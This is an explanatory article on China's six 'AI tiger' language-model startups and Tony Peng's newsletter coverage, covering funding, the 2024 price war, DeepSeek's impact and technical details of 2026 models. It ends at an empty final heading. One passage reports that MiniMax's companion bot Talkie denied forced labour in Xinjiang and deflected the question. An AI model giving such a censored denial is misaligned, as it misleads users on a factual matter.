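# Tony Peng on China's AI startups: Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI

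## Tony Peng, his newsletter and the six startups

Tony Peng writes *Recode China AI*, an English-language newsletter about China's artificial intelligence companies. Its coverage includes members of a group of six startups that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The six are Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Baichuan, StepFun and 01.AI. In 2024 journalists and investors began calling such companies "AI tigers", and by the end of that year each of the six was valued at more than $1 billion. Much of their funding came from Alibaba and Tencent, Chinese internet companies that were developing competing models. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, as Semafor reported in *Chinese AI unicorns go public* (2026).

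### Peng and his method

In his author's note for *Recode China AI* on Reletter, a newsletter directory, Peng describes himself as a former AI reporter and Baidu's former global head of communications. The newsletter had published 187 issues by early 2026. It is billed as weekly, but its schedule varies, and the archive has no posts between 7 April and 3 June 2025.

Much of the newsletter is close reading of technical reports, in which a laboratory describes how it built and trained a model. In Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*, from February 2026, Peng describes the size, design and training of four new Chinese models, then looks for patterns across them. He also comments on how the reports are written, and praises Zhipu's as one of the clearer ones. In Recode China AI's *DeepSeek's Next Move*, from about the same time, he makes a forecast about V4, a model that the Hangzhou laboratory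 DeepSeek had not yet released. He based it on the laboratory's recent papers, some changes that developers had spotted in its public code, and press reports.

In January 2025, Peng published two translated interviews within a week in *Recode China AI*. In one, MiniMax's chief executive argued that more users do not necessarily make for better models. The other, from May 2023, was the first public interview with DeepSeek's founder. These translations give readers who don't know Chinese access to the founders' own views. Other posts that year covered company news, such as Apple's choice of Alibaba and Baidu as AI partners in China. Peng's readings of technical reports need more care, because a technical report is a company's account of its own product and is better evidence of how the company built a model than of how well the model works.

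Peng used to work for Baidu, which is best known for its search engine but also develops the Ernie models and a chatbot that runs on them, so it competes directly with the startups he writes about. TechNode (2024) reported that Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, drew 12.6 million visits to its website and app in March 2024, second in China to Baidu's chatbot, which had 2.29 million more. Baichuan's founder had earlier run Sogou, once Baidu's largest rival in search. Peng is open about his connection to Baidu, and he doesn't favour the company in his February 2026 post, where he mentions its latest Ernie model in passing and notes that Zhipu's market value was approaching Baidu's. The connection is still relevant when he ranks Chinese companies.

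### The vocabulary

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It produces an answer or computer code by making that prediction repeatedly. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Many current models use a design called mixture-of-experts, which makes them much cheaper to run by using only a small part of their parameters for any given piece of text. Zhipu's GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion at a time, or about 5%.

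That piece of text is a token, a word or part of one. The Wire China, a business magazine, puts a token at about four Latin characters or one Chinese character. Most companies that build on someone else's model use it through an API, an interface that lets their software send text to the model and get text back, and they pay for the tokens they send and receive. In July 2026 Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, according to Fortune (2026). Zhipu charged $4.40 for GLM-5.2, DeepSeek charged $0.87 for V4, and Anthropic charged $50 for Fable.

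The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. (Journalists, and Peng too, often call such models "open-source".) The developer can still sell API access to customers who would rather not run the model themselves, but anyone else can sell it too, which limits what the developer can charge.

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Agents matter commercially because they process so much text. In a speech that MiniMax (2025) published, its chief executive said a chatbot conversation might have used a few thousand tokens in 2024, whereas a single agent interaction could use millions a year later. At K3's price, 3,000 output tokens cost less than five cents and a million cost $15.

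### Founders and first products

*The Emergence of the Six Little Tigers*, Liu's January 2025 cover story for the magazine Caixin Weekly, profiled all six companies. Most of the dates below come from it.

| Company | Founders and date | Main backers | Valuation in 2024 | First product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Tang Jie and Zhang Peng, June 2019 | Alibaba, Tencent | Over 20 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) | Its own language model, August 2022 |
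| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, December 2021 | Alibaba, Tencent, HongShan, Hillhouse, IDG Capital | Over $2.5 billion in March, about $3 billion by December | Glow, a social app with AI characters |
| Baichuan | Wang Xiaochuan and Ru Liyun, spring 2023 | Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, state funds | 20 billion yuan in July | Baichuan language models |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin and three others, spring 2023 | Alibaba, Monolith, Meituan, HongShan | About $2.5 billion in February | Kimi, a chatbot, autumn 2023 |
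| 01.AI | Kai-Fu Lee, March 2023 | Alibaba | Over $1 billion | Yi language models |
| StepFun | Jiang Daxin, April 2023 | Shanghai state capital, Tencent, Qiming, 5Y Capital | Over $1 billion | Step language models, March 2024 |

Four of the six were founded within the same few weeks of 2023, some months after ChatGPT appeared. They had no products to show, so investors were largely betting on the founders, who had strong records. Wang had built Sogou. Jiang had been a global vice-president at Microsoft. Lee chaired a venture capital firm, Sinovation Ventures, and was already a celebrity. A profile in The Wire China described how American media and conference organisers had treated him as an oracle on Chinese AI. Yang had a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, had worked at Google and Meta, and had led a widely cited paper on training language models. His company's Chinese name comes from the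 Pink Floyd album *The Dark Side of the Moon*.

Zhipu and MiniMax are older than the other four startups. Zhipu grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing and released its own language model three months before ChatGPT. Its co-founder, Tang, was one of the mentors of Yang, who founded Zhipu's rival Moonshot. MiniMax's founder, Yan, came from SenseTime, a computer vision company, and went into consumer apps first. After its app Glow ran into regulatory trouble, MiniMax obtained licences and released a similar app, Xingye, in August 2023. It also sells a companion app called Talkie abroad.

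Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, was the consumer hit of the group. In March 2024 Moonshot raised the amount of text Kimi could take in at once to two million Chinese characters, ten times the figure at launch, and traffic quadrupled that month. Peng later told The Wire China that Moonshot had been "one of the hottest rockstars of 2024".

### The funding rounds of 2023 and 2024

The startups began raising large sums in 2023. Alibaba and Tencent joined a round of more than $300 million for Zhipu, and in October Baichuan announced $300 million from investors that included Alibaba, Tencent and the phone maker Xiaomi. In February 2024 Alibaba led a round of about $1 billion for Moonshot, then the largest single financing of a Chinese AI startup. According to a Bloomberg report that Gulf News carried, the round raised Moonshot's valuation from $300 million to roughly $2.5 billion, less than a year after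 its founding.

Alibaba stated in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* that it had invested about $0.8 billion in Moonshot for a stake of about 36%, which later funding rounds have probably diluted. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of who owns China's leading AI companies, says no company has ever confirmed the size of the stake, but it overlooks the annual report. Just under half of the investment was credits for Alibaba's cloud computing service rather than cash, according to a Financial Times article reposted by Futu as *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*. The $0.8 billion figure therefore overstates what Moonshot could spend on salaries or advertising, though not necessarily what the deal was worth to a company that needed computing power above all.

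Next, in early March 2024, MiniMax was raising at least $600 million at a valuation of more than $2.5 billion, with Alibaba again leading the round, as Zhang (2024) reported in *Alibaba joins Silicon Valley peers like Microsoft in placing big bets*. The terms could still change. Within months of its February round, Moonshot was talking to investors including Tencent about a valuation of $3 billion before new money, according to Osawa and Liu of The Information, in *Tencent, Alibaba Place Bets on Startups Racing to Become China's OpenAI*.

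In July Baichuan completed a round of 5 billion yuan, or about $690 million. The investors included Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, and state-backed funds from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, according to Xu (2024), in *Chinese AI Startup Baichuan Bags USD690.1 Million in Series A Fundraiser*. The company's valuation rose from about $1.8 billion that spring to $2.8 billion.

StepFun raised a round in December, but the amount is unclear. *Chinese AI Unicorn Stepfun Secures $100 Million in New Funding Round* (zhangxinyue, 2024) gives $100 million in the headline and "several hundred million dollars" in the text. The investors are better established, with a Shanghai state investment company among the core backers, alongside Tencent and the venture firms Qiming and 5Y Capital.

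These rounds were large for China but small by American standards. OpenAI was valued at $157 billion in late 2024, about fifty times as much as MiniMax. Valuations have changed a lot since then. Moonshot raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion.

### Why Alibaba and Tencent backed rivals

Together, these reports list Alibaba as an investor in all six startups except StepFun. Tencent had invested in Zhipu, Baichuan, MiniMax and StepFun by the end of 2024, and WireScreen found it among Moonshot's shareholders in 2026, leaving 01.AI as the only one without a reported Tencent investment. Alibaba and Tencent were building their own models throughout. Baidu made some startup investments but concentrated on Ernie.

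One explanation is hedging. Osawa, in *What's Behind Alibaba's AI Funding Frenzy*, pointed out that China had no obvious frontrunners comparable to OpenAI and Anthropic. Dozens of startups were promoting their own models and most seemed unlikely to survive, so a multi-billion-dollar investment in a single company could easily have gone to the wrong one.

The cloud business is a second reason, and probably a stronger one for Alibaba. Growth at its cloud arm had slowed to single digits since 2022. Alibaba had also bought large numbers of Nvidia chips before the United States tightened its export controls, and it wanted to earn money from them before newer chips made them less valuable. A startup that took Alibaba's credits would train its models on Alibaba's machines. According to one person in the Financial Times article, the money stayed in an escrow account instead of going to the startup,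 and Alibaba could count it as incoming revenue. Alibaba therefore gained a customer as well as a shareholding, whichever startup won. It could follow the example of Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI in a similar way. Tencent also runs a large cloud operation, though there is much less reporting on its motives.

The startups had their own reasons to accept. Export controls had made advanced chips scarce in China, and one Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times that computing power was "actually more valuable than cash". They also had few other sources of funding. Foreign investors such as Tiger Global and SoftBank had competed to fund the previous generation of Chinese AI companies, but relations between Beijing and Washington had since worsened and Chinese venture capital was in a slump. This dependence weakened the startups' position when they negotiated prices for cloud services.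 It also meant that their shareholders were their competitors, which became awkward once the large internet companies cut the prices of their own models in May 2024.

### The label, and why DeepSeek is outside it

There were only four "AI tigers" at first. In spring 2024 the South China Morning Post's *China's 4 new 'AI tigers'* applied the name to Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, whose valuations set them apart at a time when Chinese companies had launched about 200 large language models. The phrase echoes the Four Asian Tigers, the fast-growing economies of Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, according to *Six AI tigers*, which is a copy of a Wikipedia article and not a strong source. The Chinese press had already given a similar name, the "Four Little Dragons", to SenseTime and three other computer-vision companies.

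By December 2024 StepFun and 01.AI had joined the list, and Chinese media were calling the six companies the "six tigers" or "six little tigers". All six were valued at more than $1 billion, but they were already heading in different directions. Baichuan, for example, was moving towards medicine, and 01.AI towards profits overseas.

DeepSeek was missing from the list, although its models would overshadow those of all six startups within weeks. The label ranked startups by what investors had paid for shares in them, and DeepSeek was not selling shares. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he already owned that trades using mathematical models. DeepSeek first took outside money in a June 2026 funding round, which gave commercial investors no votes.

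Usage has loosened since then. WireScreen's study from August 2026 counts five AI tigers, adding DeepSeek and dropping Baichuan and 01.AI. KrASIA's *After tech giants, a new cohort of "AI tigers" finds footing*, also from 2026, keeps the original six.

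## How the price war and DeepSeek changed the startups' plans

DeepSeek first disrupted the six startups in May 2024 by selling access to a good model at a very low price, eight months before its R1 model made it famous abroad. Within a month, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu had all offered models at very low prices or for free. This account of the price war comes from business reporters, not Peng.

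### The price war of May 2024

On 6 May DeepSeek released V2, a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, and charged 1 yuan per million tokens of input and 2 yuan per million of output. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* reports that Baidu was charging 120 yuan per million for Ernie 4.0 at the time, and places V2 among the top Chinese models for performance as well as price. Zhipu responded on 11 May by cutting the price of GLM-3-Turbo from 5 yuan per million tokens to 1.

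ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, came in on 15 May with a family of models called Doubao. The main business version cost 0.8 yuan per million tokens, which ByteDance put at 99.3% below the industry average, as Lv (2024), in *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector*, reported. (Lv gives the price in Chinese cents, evidently a slip for yuan, since Lim (2024), in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up*, and KrASIA both have the higher figure.)

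Alibaba went lower on 21 May, cutting the input price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan per million tokens to 0.5 and the prices of other Qwen models by up to 97%, according to BusinessLive (2024). About four hours later Baidu made Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite free for all business users. The next day iFlytek, which has a chatbot called Spark, cut its prices and made its lite model free. Tencent followed within hours, Deng reported in *Tencent is latest Chinese tech giant to enter LLM price war*. Tencent made Hunyuan-Lite free and cut its standard model's input price by almost 88% and output price by 50%, according to Zheng (2024) in *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*. Zhipu announced its second cut in early June.

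The cuts continued for the rest of the year. Alibaba cut prices again in September and December, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech giants continue to slash prices of LLMs*, and in December ByteDance cut the price of a model that analyzes images by 85%. The large companies didn't clearly start raising prices until spring 2026, when Alibaba and Baidu raised the price of AI computing by 34% and Tencent announced a 5% increase, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Price War Is Over*.

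### What 10 million tokens cost

A company that runs a customer service chatbot might easily use 10 million tokens in a month. The table shows what that would have cost at prices reported in May and June 2024.

| Model | Company | Yuan per million tokens | Cost of 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.0, before the cuts | Baidu | 120 | 1,200 yuan |
| GLM-4, June | Zhipu | 100 | 1,000 yuan |
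| Spark (input) | iFlytek | 21 | 210 yuan |
| Yi-Large | 01.AI | 20 | 200 yuan |
| GLM-3-Turbo, after 11 May | Zhipu | 1 | 10 yuan |
| DeepSeek-V2 (input) | DeepSeek | 1 | 10 yuan |
| Doubao Pro | ByteDance | 0.8 | 8 yuan |
| Qwen-Long (input), after 21 May | Alibaba | 0.5 | 5 yuan |

A customer of Zhipu's best model would have paid about $140 for what cost 70 cents at Alibaba, but the models were not of equal quality, and the gap between the companies is smaller than it looks. Zhipu sold one of its own models for a hundredth of what it charged for another. The free offers from Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek included their lighter models, which suit simple jobs such as sorting messages. Several of the prices cover only input, so a customer who wanted long answers would have paid more.

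The GLM-4 price is the least certain. Dong reported in TechNode that Zhipu had cut it by more than half, to 0.10 yuan per 1,000 tokens, but the same article lists the same price for GLM-4-0520, a more advanced version that Zhipu had already made cheaper in May. So the figure may be the price before the June cut, in which case 10 million tokens would have cost less than 500 yuan afterwards. That is still about a hundred times the price of Qwen-Long.

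Dong's article also shows how little a startup could earn from cheap tokens. Zhipu's models were processing more than 40 billion tokens a day. If customers had paid GLM-3-Turbo's new price for all of them, Zhipu would have earned 40,000 yuan a day, or about $2 million a year, at a time when investors valued it at $2.8 billion. At GLM-4's price, the same tokens would have brought in a hundred times as much. A startup that sold API access could accept very low prices on its small models, but it needed customers to keep paying for its large ones.

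### Why the cloud companies could afford it

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used their language models to attract customers to the rest of their cloud business. KrASIA calls the models a "storefront". A company that builds its software on Qwen is likely to rent servers, storage and databases from Alibaba too, so Alibaba can make little or nothing on the tokens and still gain. The large companies urgently wanted those customers because state telecom companies such as China Telecom and China Mobile were catching up with them in cloud computing, and AI models had so far contributed little to Baidu's cloud growth, according to Caixin Global (2024).

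Size also lowers costs. A server costs almost as much idle as busy, so each token gets cheaper as the server handles more work. ByteDance could spread requests from its own apps and outside customers across the same servers. TechNode (2024) reported that Tan Dai, who runs ByteDance's cloud unit, credited the low price to the models' structure and this kind of scheduling.

The large companies were not necessarily selling at a loss. KrASIA thought they could still make a profit, although its example was DeepSeek's owner, High-Flyer, which could earn a gross margin of more than 70% on its servers when they were fully occupied. That margin is a best case, because servers are rarely fully occupied.

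DeepSeek started the price war but was no giant, which also complicates the idea that only giants could afford low prices. But it could use High-Flyer's more than 10,000 chips, and it had no outside investors waiting for revenue. The six startups mostly had neither advantage. Some were renting computing power from the companies that were undercutting them, and the startups had no wider cloud business to make up the lost money.

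### How the startups responded

Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, denied that Zhipu was taking part in "a simple price war". According to Dong, he attributed the June cut to improvements in the underlying technology and said that Zhipu could join in "without losing money". Later that month, he and other startup executives at a Beijing conference argued that the price war would speed up the arrival of better Chinese models and help close the gap with the United States, as Cheng (2024) reported in *LLM price war sees cream rise to top*.

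MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, also favoured the price war. Sun (2024) reported in *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years, Says Founder of MiniMax* that Yan told a conference in July that lower prices would attract more users and keep them for longer, and that the extra traffic would help companies find better business models. He said companies were competing on price because most Chinese models and products were too similar for customers to choose between them on anything else.

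Neither man could easily have said that the cuts were hurting him, since both needed to keep investors and customers confident. Zhang's technical explanation is plausible up to a point. In his 2025 speech, which MiniMax published, Yan said that the cost of running leading models had fallen about tenfold in a year, which would justify a 90% price cut. But Alibaba cut Qwen-Long's price fortyfold overnight, so that decision must have been at least partly commercial.

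On the day of Alibaba's announcement, 01.AI's founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said that his company would stay out of the price war and keep charging 20 yuan per million tokens for Yi-Large, its newest model. Alibaba's Qwen-Long had cost the same until that day. Yi-Large now cost forty times as much as Qwen-Long, and 01.AI had to convince customers that it was worth the difference.

### Six product bets

The price war made it risky to depend on selling tokens, so each startup's other products mattered more. Moonshot had relied on Kimi, a free chatbot that let a student or an analyst paste in a whole book or a stack of company reports and ask questions about them. Kimi could accept two million Chinese characters, at least fifteen times as many as ByteDance's best Doubao model in May 2024. But a free chatbot needs an audience before it can earn anything, and ByteDance already had one. Doubao reached 172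 million monthly users by December 2025, helped by traffic from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. By then, the cost of winning users had pushed startups away from mass-market apps (Caixin Global, 2025).

MiniMax had a wider range of products. Alongside its companion apps, Talkie and Xingye, it was developing tools to generate video and sound, and it served more than 30,000 business clients, including Tencent and Xiaomi. Yan said in July 2024 that Chinese models had error rates of 60 to 70%, against 30 to 40% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Errors matter much less in a chat with a fictional boyfriend than in legal advice, so companion apps were probably a sensible place to start. Selling them abroad raised another problem, because Chinese models have to follow Beijing's censorship rules. When Fortune (2025) asked Talkie whether Uyghurs faced forced labour in Xinjiang, the bot denied it and asked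 to change the subject.

Zhipu concentrated on institutions. It told reporters in June 2024 that it had 300,000 business customers, though that figure doesn't show how many of them paid or how much. It also ran a consumer chatbot, Zhipu Qingyan, but businesses were the more natural market for a company with university roots and state investors. A customer that has built a model into its own systems is also slower to leave for a lower list price than someone using a free app is to switch apps.

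The other three made narrower choices. Baichuan turned towards medicine, where specialist knowledge might matter more than general ability. StepFun bet on multimodal models, which work with images, video or sound as well as text. 01.AI aimed to sell a strong general model at a price that would cover its costs. Of the six, it was the most vulnerable to any competitor offering the same quality for less.

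### Yan's argument about users

On 20 January 2025 Peng published his translation of the interview with Yan under the headline "Why More Users Don't Necessarily Lead to Better AI Models". The subtitle adds that Yan considers it a bad idea to apply the logic of the mobile internet to AI development. Peng's decision to translate and publish the interview suggests that he found Yan's argument interesting, but it doesn't show that he agrees with it.

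The logic that Yan rejected had worked very well for companies like ByteDance. A short-video app uses what each person watches to choose the next video, so more users mean better recommendations, which attract more users. If chatbots worked the same way, a startup would be right to spend heavily on advertising early, because its users would improve the product and rivals would never catch up. But chatbot conversations are much less useful for this, because they show what people ask and rarely contain the correct answer to a question the model got wrong.

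ByteDance disagreed. When Tan launched Doubao's low prices, he said that "large usage polishes a good model" and also makes it cheaper to run. It's hard to dispute that usage lowers running costs, but Yan denied that it makes the model better. This matters a great deal to a startup that can't outspend ByteDance on users, because it has a future only if a model can become good without heavy usage.

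Yan's position fits awkwardly with his remarks six months earlier, when he welcomed the price war for the traffic it would bring. The two can be reconciled, since in July he was talking about finding a business model and in January about improving the technology. His January argument was also convenient for a company with far less reach than ByteDance. But MiniMax has kept to it. At the Shanghai Forum in 2026, one of its vice-presidents argued that each jump in a model's intelligence creates a new market, citing coding tools, which people who can't program had begun to use.

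Events soon supported Yan. DeepSeek had almost no consumer audience when it released R1, on the same day Peng published the interview. The model drew users to DeepSeek, and a month later Peng reported 100 million downloads. Meanwhile, Kimi's large audience had given Moonshot no obvious technical lead.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the retreat of Baichuan and 01.AI

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI had introduced the approach with o1 a few months earlier. R1 performed about as well as o1, and DeepSeek published its method and let anyone download the model. This hurt the six startups more than the price war had. They could no longer tell investors that they were the best independent Chinese labs, and a customer who wanted a strong Chinese model could now get one for free.

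Moonshot released its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day. Peng's post three days later treated the two models as equals, describing both as rivals to o1. But KrASIA's *China's "AI tigers" return to the ring* says that Moonshot had rushed out k1.5 as a stopgap and that it made little impression. Peng was judging the models largely as research, and a good technical result can fail to win attention when a better story appears at the same time.

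Most of the startups went quiet over the following months. KrASIA reported that by early July about 41% of staff at the six companies had marked themselves as open to new jobs on Maimai, a Chinese professional network. Without an earlier figure for comparison, it's hard to say how much of that was due to DeepSeek.

Baichuan and 01.AI never went back to competing on general models. Both were absent from the wave of releases in July 2025 and from that month's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, where their rivals exhibited. According to Caixin Global, several of the startups had stopped competing to build general models by the end of the year, while Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot continued.

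R1 probably sped up this retreat more than it caused it. Baichuan had been moving into medicine since 2024. Hong Tao, the co-founder who had led its early efforts to make money, left in December, a month before R1, and Jiang's *Chinese AI start-up Baichuan loses co-founder in latest industry shake-up* noted that senior people had already left 01.AI and Moonshot. The Wire China (2025) reported big changes to Baichuan's leadership and strategy in March, and news broke in July that a second co-founder, Xie Jian, was also leaving, according to AI Proem's *"Four Tigers" Fate Divides*. R1 hurt 01.AI more directly. The company's plan depended on customers paying extra for high quality, which R1 offered for almost nothing.

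### Kimi K2 and Moonshot's recovery

Moonshot responded to R1 by starting to publish the weights of its Kimi models, which had been closed until then. On 11 July 2025 it released Kimi K2, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, of which it uses some 32 billion for each token. Moonshot's engineers told The Wire China that K2 relied heavily on DeepSeek's work. Yang Zhilin, the company's founder, said one of the main advances was getting more out of each piece of training data.

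R1 changed how Moonshot released K2, but did not prompt the model, which Moonshot had been working on since late 2024. DeepSeek had shown that a small company could become famous by letting developers download its work. Kyle Chan, a Princeton researcher who studies Chinese technology, told The Wire China that once a leading company has done this, it is safer for others to follow. MiniMax had reached a similar conclusion slightly earlier, and released its first open models in January 2025. In KrASIA's *Forget the price wars*, Yan said that if he could start again, he would have done so "on day one".

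K2 was popular with developers. By late July it ranked sixth by use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. K2 also surprised Zhipu, which had been preparing GLM-4.5 as its own model for coding and agents and learned K2's technical details only on the day K2 came out. Zhipu hurried through the last month of training and released GLM-4.5 on 28 July, three days after StepFun's Step-3. Together with MiniMax's releases in June, these models made four of the six startups competitive again, although KrASIA warned that China had more such models than it needed.

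That September, Peng told The Wire China that Moonshot had lost momentum after DeepSeek's success in January and regained it because K2 was cheap for what it could do and worked well in agents. This matches the other reporting, and he is right to emphasize price and agents. Kimi had become famous in 2024 for a feature of a consumer app, but Moonshot's recovery came from developers, who had different reasons for choosing a model and were willing to pay for it.

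Peng also expected K2 to take some of Anthropic's customers, since Anthropic had just banned sales to Chinese companies. He said Anthropic's models had been "really popular among Chinese developers", particularly for building agents, and that nothing comparable had existed until K2. Moonshot charged less than a third of OpenAI's price at the time, which made K2 an affordable replacement. It is unclear how many developers switched, but later Kimi models found customers outside China. Fortune reported that by July 2026 the American coding company Cursor had used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and the delivery company DoorDash was giving lower-level work to Kimi K2.6.

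## What Peng sees in the startups' 2026 models

By early 2026 Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax were competing with Alibaba and DeepSeek for the developers who had adopted Kimi K2. All of them except DeepSeek released a new flagship model in the weeks before Chinese New Year, which fell on 17 February. In Recode China AI, Peng attributes the rush to a rumour that DeepSeek would release V4 before the holiday and make everyone else's models irrelevant. His post covers Zhipu's GLM-5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, MiniMax's M2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus. He calls GLM-5 the best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-Plus the most ambitious and M2.5 a more incremental release. The companies' own reports support all but a few of his technical explanations.

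### Using less of the model for each token

All four are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a model with 384 experts, eight of which process any one token. Other parts of the model run for every token, so the share of parameters in use is slightly higher than the share of experts in use.

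| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% |
| MiniMax M2 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | 4.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |

Peng gives no figures for M2.5 but presumes its design is close to its predecessor's. The numbers for M2 come from MiniMax's report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

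The computation needed to process a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use. GLM-5 therefore needs about a nineteenth of the computation of a conventional model of the same size, and K2.5 about a thirty-second. K2.5 is the larger model but needs less computation per token.

Hardware costs fall by less, because any of the experts could be needed for the next token and the operator has to keep them all in memory. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5's weights alone take up 744 gigabytes. A small company running the model for itself can't spread the cost of that memory over thousands of users, as a busy API service can.

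Peng's other example of sparsity concerns attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the work. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about half a million comparisons, and one of 200,000 tokens, roughly GLM-5's limit, needs about 20 billion.

GLM-5 avoids most of this with a method from DeepSeek. A small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention step uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores. At the end of a 200,000-token document, that is about 1% of the text. The overall saving is much smaller than that figure suggests, because the indexer still has to scan every earlier token. Zhipu's technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), puts the reduction in attention computation on long texts at a factor of 1.5 to 2.

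Peng says the method saves this computation "without sacrificing quality", which is nearly right. In Zhipu's comparison, the sparse version matched or beat the full version on three tests with long texts, but scored 63.0 against 66.3 on HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from different documents. The change also took little extra training. Zhipu first trained GLM-5 with ordinary attention and then adapted it using 20 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of its training data.

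### How Zhipu trained GLM-5 on long tasks

Peng thinks Zhipu stood out most in the later stages of training, where GLM-5 learned to work as an agent. Zhipu used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times and two fixes work. If a working fix scores one point and a failed one scores zero, the average is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards each success with a weight of 0.75 and away from each failure with a weight of 0.25.

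This works well if all the attempts take about the same time, but an agent might spend three minutes on one bug and two hours on another. In the usual arrangement, expensive chips sit idle until the slowest attempt has finished.

Zhipu avoided the wait by giving the two jobs to separate chips. One set runs the model and produces attempts without stopping. When enough attempts have finished, the other set trains the model on them, and after every few updates it sends the new version back to the first set. Peng writes that fast tasks update the model immediately, but that is slightly too simple, because their finished attempts wait for a full batch.

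The drawback is that some of the data is out of date. A two-hour attempt might begin with version 10 of the model and end with version 15, and by then the model may have lost the habits that the attempt would correct. Zhipu therefore checks each token by dividing the probability that the current model gives it by its probability when the model wrote it:

r = probability now / probability then

If r is close to 1, the token's probability has barely changed, and training uses the token. If r is outside set limits, training ignores it. With limits of 0.8 and 1.3, for example, training would use a token whose probability had risen from 50% to 55% (r = 1.1) but ignore one whose probability had risen from 50% to 90% (r = 1.8). Zhipu also discards whole attempts that began too many model versions ago. It accepts some remaining bias because removing it would mean storing a long series of old models.

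Peng lists a technique called token-in-token-out among these corrections, but it mainly solves a different problem. If the training chips receive an attempt as plain text, they have to split it into tokens again and may split it differently, in which case the scores no longer match the tokens the model produced. Zhipu avoids this by passing on the original tokens.

### Moonshot's Agent Swarm

Moonshot designed K2.5's Agent Swarm to speed up work that is slow when an agent does one thing at a time. A single agent would need a very long chain of searches, for instance, to find the founders and latest funding of 100 companies. In Agent Swarm, a coordinator divides the job among sub-agents that work simultaneously, with up to 100 of them according to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*.

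Peng considers this the most novel idea in the K2.5 report. He explains that Moonshot's main design choice is to train only the coordinator and leave the sub-agents frozen, because it is hard to tell which of them deserves credit for a result. If 20 sub-agents contribute to a correct answer, some may have made mistakes that didn't affect it, and training them all on the outcome would reinforce those mistakes.

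Peng doesn't mention that the coordinator can still learn to do everything through one agent, or to create dozens of pointless sub-agents. To discourage this, Moonshot added small rewards for creating sub-agents and for completing their parts of the job, then reduced both to zero during training so that only the final result counted. It also measured the time each stage took by its slowest sub-agent. If three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 30 steps, plus the coordinator's own. The coordinator can lower this count by splitting up the 30-step job, but not by adding more short ones.

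In Moonshot's tests, the swarm was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent on broad searches, and K2.5's score on one of them, WideSearch, rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. Peng mentions that K2.5 reportedly beats closed models at search, but this depends on the setup. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information online, K2.5 scored 60.6% on its own, below GPT-5.2's reported 65.8%. It scored 74.9% when it could clear out old search results, and 78.4% as a swarm.

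### MiniMax's Forge and the claims for M2.5

Peng compares Forge, MiniMax's training system, to Zhipu's because both separate producing attempts from training on them. *Forge* (2026) emphasizes separating the training system from the agent at least as much. Customers often write their own software to give an agent its tools and control what it sees, and a model trained with one version of this software can do badly with another. In Forge, any agent can send its requests to the model through a gateway, where the system collects training data. MiniMax connected hundreds of kinds of agent software this way.

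MiniMax also had to deal with slow tasks, so Forge uses a moving window to control the order in which the model learns from tasks. With 1,000 tasks and a window of 300, Forge can take any finished task from the first 300, but it has to leave the 301st until the window moves. If it always took whatever finished first, the model would train on mostly easy tasks at the start and a cluster of hard ones later, which makes training unstable. If it kept strictly to the original order, one slow task would hold up all the others.

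MiniMax's most striking claim for M2.5 is that the model completes 30% of the company's tasks autonomously and writes 80% of its new code. MiniMax reports these figures itself, without defining a task or saying how much employees correct afterwards. Peng is wary of the 30% figure, calling it either the most confident or the most audacious claim of the season.

Peng is less careful with M2.5's win rate of about 59% against other models on office work, which comes from an in-house test judged by a language model. The evidence for the model's coding is better. mlabonne (2026) reported that OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, ranked M2.5 fourth in its own index, behind two versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.2 Codex.

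### Peng's three patterns

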